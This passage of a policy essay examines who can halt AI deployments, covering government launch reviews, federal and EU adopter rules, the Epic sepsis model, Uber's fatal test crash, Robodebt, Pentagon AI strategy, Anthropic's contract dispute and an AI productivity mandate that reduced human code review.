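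The government had people who understood Fable, but they weren't the people with the authority to stop it, and this was a bigger problem than a lack of expertise. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government and AISI. According to Sexton, the officials whom Amazon alerted hadn't taken part in those earlier safety evaluations. A law could require whoever signs a blocking order to get a written assessment from the testing agency first and to publish as much of it as secrecy allows.

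The most serious objection to government stops is that they can be misused for political ends. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of its models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had accused it of "fear-mongering". Sexton asks whether officials would have treated a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same way. The delay to Sol is some evidence that they weren't simply punishing Anthropic, since OpenAI had better relations with the White House and still had to wait. But officials discussed a request with OpenAI, while they gave Anthropic a 90-minute ultimatum. According to Quartz, Altman was also then discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI, which would let the government gain financially from blocking another developer.

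Sexton replies that the White House can already decide which models are released, so a statute would restrain a power that exists anyway. This is largely right if the statute requires published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. But a statute would also give that power a firm legal basis. At present, a company can argue in court that the Commerce Department has no authority over hosted models, and might win. Under a badly written approval law, the company would lose that argument, and a hostile president could block its models indefinitely.

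Requiring approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. If a review costs a developer $10 million in staff time and testing (another invented number), that is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, warns of regulatory capture that would let only a few models through. Exempting small companies would solve this, but a small company can also release a dangerous model. It would be better to base the rule on what a model can do and have the government pay for the tests.

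Prior approval looks justified for publishing the weights of a model with severe capabilities, because nobody can withdraw them later. The case for requiring it is less clear for a hosted model. A short mandatory notice period would give most of the benefit if the government could extend it for stated reasons and had a lawful way to restrict the model after launch. This would resemble the review of Sol, but with rules that every developer could read beforehand.

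Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Even a moderate approval law would be hard to pass soon, because Trump opposes binding regulation and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks 60 Senate votes for an AI bill are probably within reach. Wiblin expects narrower measures to have a better chance, such as protecting model weights from theft, and perhaps also mandatory incident reports and "kill switches".

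## Who decides whether an organisation adopts an AI system

Even if a government agency approved every frontier launch, each hospital, benefits office or employer would still have to decide whether to use the model. A developer tests a model in general, but an adopter has to judge one use of it, with its own data and staff. A model that works well in one place may work badly in another. In a study of nine hospitals in one network, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. No single accuracy figure from the vendor could have been right for all nine hospitals.

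### Who takes part

Adoption usually begins with an executive sponsor who wants the system and has a budget for it. Several other people then get a say, and each judges something different.

| Participant | What they judge | How they can stop the adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Executive sponsor | Whether the benefit justifies the price | Withdraw the money |
| Procurement | The price, the contract and the right to leave it | Refuse to buy |
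| Security | Which data and systems the tool can reach | Refuse to connect it |
| Legal | Liability, privacy and discrimination | Usually only advise against it |
| AI or clinical governance committee | Whether the tool is accurate and safe enough for this use | Withhold approval, if the organisation's rules require it |
| The people who will use it | Whether it helps with the actual work | Report faults, or ignore the tool |

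Not all of these people review every tool. The sepsis tool came with the record system that many hospitals had already bought from Epic, so a hospital could probably switch it on without a new purchase for procurement to question. Researchers who later tested the tool partly blamed this easy integration, along with loose federal rules, for its spread to hundreds of hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

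Users have the least formal power over adoption, although they see the most of how the system works in practice. A nurse who ignores a bad alarm has in effect stopped using it, but nobody records that as a decision, and the alarm keeps interrupting her colleagues.

### US federal agencies

A new AI system in a US agency usually needs two separate approvals. The first is the ordinary authorisation to operate, which a policy called Circular A-130 requires for federal information systems. A senior manager called the authorising official looks at the security and privacy risks and either accepts them on the agency's behalf or refuses, and the system can't run without this person's signature.

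The second approval, which concerns what the AI will do, comes from the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025). Its stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overturn that conclusion at any time.

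Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system in a way that reflects real conditions. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can query the model and check its answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, its data, the expected costs and benefits, and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system then reviews the assessment. A named official reads the reviewer's comments and signs to accept the risk.

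The signature shows who is responsible. But the Office of Management and Budget wants agencies to choose signers "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably officials who answer for the results of the programme that will use the AI. These officials know the work well, but they also have the most to gain from a new tool. The reviewer, who is more detached, can't block anything.

The Chief AI Officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, must confirm each waiver every year, and must report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows. These are fairly good controls,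 but the same officer's first duty in the memorandum is to promote AI adoption. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes a White House fact sheet that describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waiver process dates from the Biden administration.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The memorandum sets no maximum scale or duration, so a pilot could become routine before anyone does the full assessment.

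Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met the minimum practices for high-impact AI. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" the AI function. The agency must also have a plan for suspending a system that performs badly, and must stop using the system if it can't reduce the risk enough. Most AI companies have not accepted so strong a duty for their own launches. The duty covers both existing and new systems, but not national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the rules on high-impact AI.

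### The EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires any organisation that uses a high-risk AI system (a "deployer") to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend its use and tell the provider and the national regulator without undue delay. An employer must also tell its workers before it uses such a system on them.

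Article 27 also requires an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the organisation has to describe how and how often it will use it, who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs. It sends the result to the regulator but needn't wait for approval. The adopter therefore still decides whether to go ahead, as an American agency does.

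None of this is in force yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. Until December 2027, data protection or discrimination law may require an employer to stop using hiring software that goes wrong, but the AI Act will not.

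The duty to suspend will also work better for faults that plainly present a risk, such as injuring people, than for missed cases. A system that misses most of the cases it should find might not look dangerous to its users, since the patients it overlooks were already ill.

### Local validation in hospitals

American hospitals rely mostly on their own rules. A larger hospital may have a clinical AI committee of doctors, nurses, computer specialists and managers that approves tools and monitors them afterwards. The most useful thing it can ask for is local validation, which means testing the tool on the hospital's own patients.

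Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, recommend running a model silently before introducing it in a new clinical setting. The model scores real patients, but staff don't see the scores. After a few months, the hospital compares the scores with what happened to the patients. It can then work out how many cases the model would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised, and choose an alarm threshold that suits its wards.

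A silent run is also the best time to measure accuracy, because nobody has acted on the scores. Suppose a tool in use raises alarms for 100 patients, 20 of whom would become seriously ill without help. If early treatment prevents the illness in 10 of them, only 10 alarms will look correct afterwards, and the tool will seem half as accurate as it is. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) notes that this distortion grows as the tool gets better at improving outcomes. A hospital could avoid it by hiding the scores for some patients at random, but that becomes hard to justify once doctors depend on them.

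Many hospitals use predictive models without checking their accuracy on local data. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 61% of those using predictive models had done this check, and 44% had checked the models for bias.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is hard to recognise early, when treatment works best. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the software combines details such as a patient's age, laboratory results and medicines into a score, and a high enough score triggers an alert.

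In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on past records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores with their own definition of sepsis, based on federal surveillance criteria and on diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs.

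Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, about 7%. At the alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 181 in every 1,000. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed 1,709. Alerts were right 12% of the time, slightly better than the 7% expected from picking patients at random.

Even the correct alerts often came too late to help. The model caught 843 patients, but all but 183 of them received timely antibiotics anyway. Those 183 amount to about four patients a week, out of roughly 150 flagged stays.

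Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, while the Michigan study found 0.63. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, which were also among the model's inputs. The model could therefore score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, in a later study of 77,000 patients, the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only the data from before treatment or tests. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and didn't accuse Epic of a faulty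 analysis.

Other hospitals got better results. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) describes a 746-bed hospital in South Carolina that first ran the model silently and then chose its own threshold of 5. Sensitivity was 86%, and about a third of the alerts were right. After the hospital switched the alerts on, deaths among high-scoring patients who hadn't yet had suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hospital identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, and other things may have changed between the two periods. But the same model may have been worth using there and not in Michigan. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director also says that a trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, an Ohio health system, ended early because the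 alerts and the team's way of handling them worked so well.

### Who switched it off in Michigan

Michigan Medicine's clinical AI committee turned off the alerts in April 2020, more than a year before the publication of the 2021 study that people sometimes assume was the reason. Published accounts attribute the decision to nurses' complaints of too many alerts during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* identifies the committee as the Clinical Intelligence Committee. Singh chaired it, so he may already have had doubts about the model.

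Later evidence supported the nurses. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, mainly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but alerts rose by 43%.

The rise doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, because the patients who remained were sicker on average and the 24-hospital study didn't measure accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues, who include Singh, believe the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was working on patients unlike those it was trained on. The committee didn't need to settle this before acting, because the alerts were taking up nurses' time in an emergency and it could easily switch them back on if they turned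 out to be right.

Michigan later turned the alerts back on, using the original model until it moved to a new version. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decided to "decommission" the model, but the 24-hospital study more accurately calls the decision a pause. The published accounts don't say when the alerts resumed or what the committee required first, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause was enforced or simply lapsed.

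### What has changed since

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Epic also adopted an international definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

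Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's, just after each had adopted version 2. The new model performed better than the old one at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. When they set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's could miss many cases or be overwhelmed by alerts.

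Michigan again had the weakest results, and the 60% overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught there. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42%.

An adopter now gets a better tool that it can tune, and independent evidence that it still has to check the tool locally.

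### What to fix before starting

The Michigan committee had to decide during a pandemic whether its alerts had become intolerable. An organisation can make this decision easier by writing a stop rule before the system goes live. The rule needs to state what the organisation will measure, what value triggers a halt, who can order a halt alone, and what staff will do without the system.

Whether the rule ever works can depend on which measure it uses. The weekly figures from the 24 hospitals are a good test because they show what several possible rules would have done in 2020.

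| Days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7–13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14–20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21–27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28–34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Suppose the rule is to halt when the weekly figure reaches one and a half times its normal level. The share of patients with an alert, normally about 9%, would have passed that limit in the week of days 14 to 20. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so the rule would have signalled a halt at about the same time or slightly earlier. It wouldn't have caused a false alarm in the eight weeks before the pandemic, when the share stayed at 9% or 10%. A rule based on the total number of alerts would have taken two weeks longer, because the falling number of patients hid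 the change.

Accuracy matters more than the number of alerts, but it takes longer to measure. If a tool's sensitivity drops from 60% to 45%, a hospital needs about 67 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with an ordinary statistical test. Based on the 2026 study, Michigan's main hospital would see that many in about six days. A hospital with a tenth as many cases would need two months, plus time to confirm who had sepsis. A sensible rule would use the alert rate to decide on a quick halt and check accuracy in regular reviews.

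The adopter also has to define its accuracy measure precisely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports an AUROC for version 2 of 0.86 when it counts each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when it counts every score the model produces. Without an agreed method, supporters and critics of the tool could each cite the figure that suited them. AUROC is also a poor guide to workload. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, the alert rates of three models at one hospital rose gradually over the years while their AUROC stayed about the same.

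According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, American and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in a model's performance, and many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to do this.

Next, the rule should name someone who can halt the tool without asking anyone. A committee that meets once a month is too slow, because at the rate of days 28 to 34 the average hospital in the study would have received more than 1,800 alerts in a month. The nurse in charge of each shift would be a better choice, with the power to silence the alerts across the hospital for up to three days. Only the committee should be able to restart the tool after a longer halt, since people on a busy shift shouldn't have to work out whether the fault has gone. Nurses also need an easy way to report problems, and Finlayson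 and colleagues add that nurses should be told what the committee did about them.

### Why a stop needs a fallback

The nurse in charge will stop using the tool only if her patients will be better off without it, which depends on what replaces it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that nurses used to check every patient for sepsis on each shift and caught 50 of every 100 cases early. The hospital buys a tool that catches 60 and ends the checks. A year later, a change in the laboratory's software makes the tool less accurate, and it catches only 40.

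If the nurses can still do the old checks, switching the tool off raises the number of patients caught in time from 40 to 50 in every 100. But if they have lost the habit, the number falls to 20, so 20 more patients in every 100 get treatment late. The nurse has the same written authority to switch the tool off in both cases, but in the second she would be right not to use it. The hospital then keeps running a tool that catches fewer patients than the old checks did.

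This may already be happening to some extent. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the model silently side by side but couldn't, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that can't silence its alerts for a planned test would presumably struggle to do so in a hurry. Michigan was in a better position in 2020. Judging by the earlier study, its clinicians were already treating most of the patients the model caught, so a pause put few people at risk.

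Federal agencies could get into the same difficulty. A benefits office might handle 1,000 claims a day with AI and keep only enough staff to process 200 by hand. If it discontinued the system, it would have 8,000 unprocessed claims after ten working days. The Chief AI Officer could then argue that compliance would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, one of the two grounds for a waiver under M-25-21. By letting its manual procedure lapse, the agency would have created its own excuse for keeping a system that breaks the rules. The Office of Management and Budget requires a fail-safe where practicable, and a plan for discontinuing a system that performs badly, but it doesn't expressly tell agencies to keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand.

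For sepsis, the fallback could be the simple clinical rules that hospitals used before AI tools, such as checking for an abnormal temperature, pulse, breathing rate or white blood cell count. These rules are less accurate than a good model, but nurses can apply them without it. The hospital should write down who will do the checks and how often, and make sure it can turn off the alerts without losing the rest of its record system. It should also practise working without the alerts, which one ward could do for a shift every few months, with extra staff on hand. If the ward can't cope, the hospital needs to retrain its nurses or hire more before it relies on anyone's power to switch the tool off.

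## How adoption stops are overridden

Developers often override a stop because waiting loses them sales. Adopters usually don't sell the AI they use, so they face other pressures. For example, a hospital may have a stop rule, a practised fallback and a nurse with the authority to switch a tool off, and still keep a bad tool running because a senior manager needs it to succeed.

Savings that the organisation has already budgeted can override a stop. If next year's budget assumes that an AI system will save $10 million, whoever stops the system has to say which service to cut instead. Targets for AI use have a similar effect. A manager who must get 80% of staff to use a tool falls behind the target whenever a team rejects it, even if the team is right to do so.

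Sunk costs also keep bad systems going. Suppose an organisation has spent $8 million on a system and would need another $2 million to finish it, but the finished system would be worth only $1.5 million. The organisation should stop, since the $8 million is gone either way. But then somebody would have to explain the $8 million now, which continuing would postpone.

An adopter can also depend so heavily on one supplier that leaving would halt its own work. It may also fear falling behind a business rival or, if it is an army, an enemy. People rarely write such motives down, so the best evidence comes from official inquiries, court cases and internal records.

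### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was both the developer of the driving software and the deploying organisation, but its most important mistakes were in how it ran the cars on public roads. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

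The car was a Volvo that came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

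Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of how she had been moving. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. It didn't warn the operator during that second. If it still couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could.

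The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it switched to one so that it could run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

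On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing group, emailed a warning to executives and lawyers. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Fortune (2018) reports that the head of the division was among the recipients. Miller also asked Uber to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

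The NTSB reports that Uber's records show only 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have been counting damage that happened while people were driving. Uber's records and his count therefore don't establish that the software was hitting something every other day, though his email was reason enough to investigate.

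Nobody had ordered the tests to stop, so strictly speaking Uber didn't override a stop. The public accounts also don't show whether the executives had rejected Miller's advice or just hadn't acted on it after five days. Uber had made the more important decisions earlier, when it gave up automatic braking, which can stop a car without anyone's permission, and a second person in the car, who can shout a warning. It gave up the braking to avoid interference between radars and the second person to test more cars. Each decision may have looked tolerable because other protections remained.

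After the crash, Uber changed its radar's frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority. It resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, with Volvo's braking on and two people in the car. Uber could presumably have made these repairs before the crash if it had been willing to test fewer cars or start later.

### Legal warnings about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used automation but not AI. From 2015, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. The scheme relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year.

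Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her $26,000 over the whole year would show her earning $1,000 a fortnight while she was on benefits, so she would appear to owe money. In the summary of its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the government used it, didn't produce accurate results.

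Lawyers had objected before the scheme began. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services received advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. But another department, Human Services, had devised the scheme and had made clear that it would develop the proposal alone. SBS's *Legal advice showed the robodebt scheme needed changes to proceed* reports that the Royal Commission heard Social Services did not pass the advice on. The people building the scheme could therefore carry on without answering the objection.

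Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the Robodebt scheme stayed in place despite several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging. Each tribunal decision settled only one person's case, so the government could obey it and keep averaging everyone else's income.

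*‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) says that in September 2017, when people were already questioning whether averaging was lawful, the legal team at Social Services sought advice to justify it. Finding legal support for an existing scheme is easier than determining whether it is legal. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that the legal teams in both departments were "compromised".

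The scheme was hard to stop for financial reasons. The minister for social services had proposed it as a budget measure, and the government expanded it in later budgets. Stopping it would have meant giving up the expected income and admitting that the government might have to repay what it had already collected, an amount that grew with every debt it recovered. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method came into use, and was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme had failed the public.

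The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and accuses ministers in the previous government of ignoring repeated warnings. The accusation comes from the ministers' political opponents, but the evidence about the 2014 advice doesn't depend on it.

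Robodebt failed where many organisations are weak, since their lawyers can usually advise against a system but not stop it. Two fairly simple rules might have helped. The first would have required the written legal advice to accompany the proposal wherever it went, including to the minister. The second would have required the government, when a tribunal rejected the method itself, to either appeal the decision or suspend the method for everyone.

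### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum on 9 January. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, tells his senior staff that "speed wins" and that they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

Hegseth's memorandum lists authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they hold up the use of AI. In a speech quoted by Air University, he said the department now treated these barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement. The memorandum doesn't specify what evidence the board needs to grant a waiver, and it creates no equivalent body that can halt a system. Civilian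 agencies must at least justify such waivers in writing and report them.

He also wants the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. Officials will measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Usage and mission results will largely determine future funding. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources.

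There is a reasonable argument for these overrides. An army can't choose when its enemy attacks, and soldiers may die because they lack a tool the other side has. If software improves every few months, a two-year approval process means troops get an outdated version, which may also be less reliable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has argued that the department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano. Hegseth wants small teams to try systems in the field and report back within days, which can expose faults that a laboratory would miss. The overrides are still limited, because Hegseth's board can't waive requirements set by law.

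The argument works best for uses where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. But Hegseth's memorandum covers office work as well as AI agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Staff can correct a bad draft, but learning from field experience can't undo the deaths if a wrongly chosen target is a house full of people. Thirty days may be enough to check that a new model still formats reports correctly, but it is very little time to establish that it rarely misidentifies a target.

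The targets could also hide bad results. If a commander switches off an unreliable planning tool, her unit's usage falls and the tool may lose funding. Cutting the funding is sensible if the tool is useless, and the measure of mission impact might confirm that she was right to switch it off. But if her superiors look mainly at usage, she will do better to leave the tool on and ignore it. The department could avoid this by counting a well-documented halt as a valid result.

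### Anthropic's refusal

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, which was then negotiating with the department, refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the company argued current models weren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves and had civil and ethical concerns about surveillance. The Pentagon replied that private companies shouldn't dictate how the military operates.

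Both sides had a reasonable point. A supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a lawful use can still be unsafe. But voters can't remove a company's management as they can a government, and a commander can't have a tool fail to carry out an order halfway through an operation. The obvious solution was for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. Annett and Giordano note that it already planned to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on its networks.

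On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which stood to lose a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million as well as other business, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology, which is hard to reconcile with labeling it a risk because the proposal implied that Claude was essential.

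Anthropic brought two lawsuits, because the Pentagon had relied on two different legal provisions, and got opposite results.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, by two votes to one |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude might refuse authorised work |
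| Effect | Blocks the designation that Hegseth announced in February | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Lin found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, so it couldn't secretly interfere with them after delivery. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. They relied on the company's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude, and thought it might add more.

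Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her distinction between open and hidden restrictions seems important for safety. A customer can plan around a limit that a supplier announces before the sale, but not a hidden one. If the law treats both as sabotage, suppliers have less reason to disclose what their models won't do.

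In late September 2026, both rulings were in effect and Anthropic was considering a further appeal. Other federal agencies could still use its products under the Washington ruling.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer. It could withhold only its own model, so the Pentagon remained free to pursue the same uses with a supplier that accepted "any lawful use". A supplier's refusal can block a use only if no other supplier has a good enough model or if the others refuse too. Otherwise, it can still delay the use while the customer changes systems, and the delay will be longer for a customer that has come to depend on one model. After this dispute, other suppliers also know that refusing may lose them a customer.

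### A mandate to double output

Employers can make AI use compulsory. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions this case and examines in detail what happened at another software company that set an ambitious target.

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product, so the reviewer can stop that change from being released.

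He and colleagues had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after that developer began using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using developers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimates cover the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months.

Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of that increase was due to AI. The study's main estimate of the gain from adopting and using the tools was 1.46 times, and two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption below 1.2 times. Very little changed when the company announced the target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. Developers don't seem to have inflated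 the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the typical one got larger.

The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
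| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their share because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, about 11 got no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them got no human review, nine times as many. People also commented on more pull requests, about 65 compared with 39 on the same scale, but they couldn't keep pace with the code. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

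None of this shows that the software got worse. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes than before, and bug fixes didn't become more common after AI-written changes. But He and colleagues lacked data on defects, outages and how easy the code will be to maintain, and problems with any of these could take longer to appear. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may gain less.

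The study doesn't mention a rule requiring human review of every change, so it isn't clear that anybody overrode a stop. Human review shrank because the target counted only merged code. The company could have set a second target for human review and decided in advance which changes could skip it. Then, when the reviewers fell behind, it would have had to choose openly between slowing down and lowering the standard.

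### The cost of not adopting

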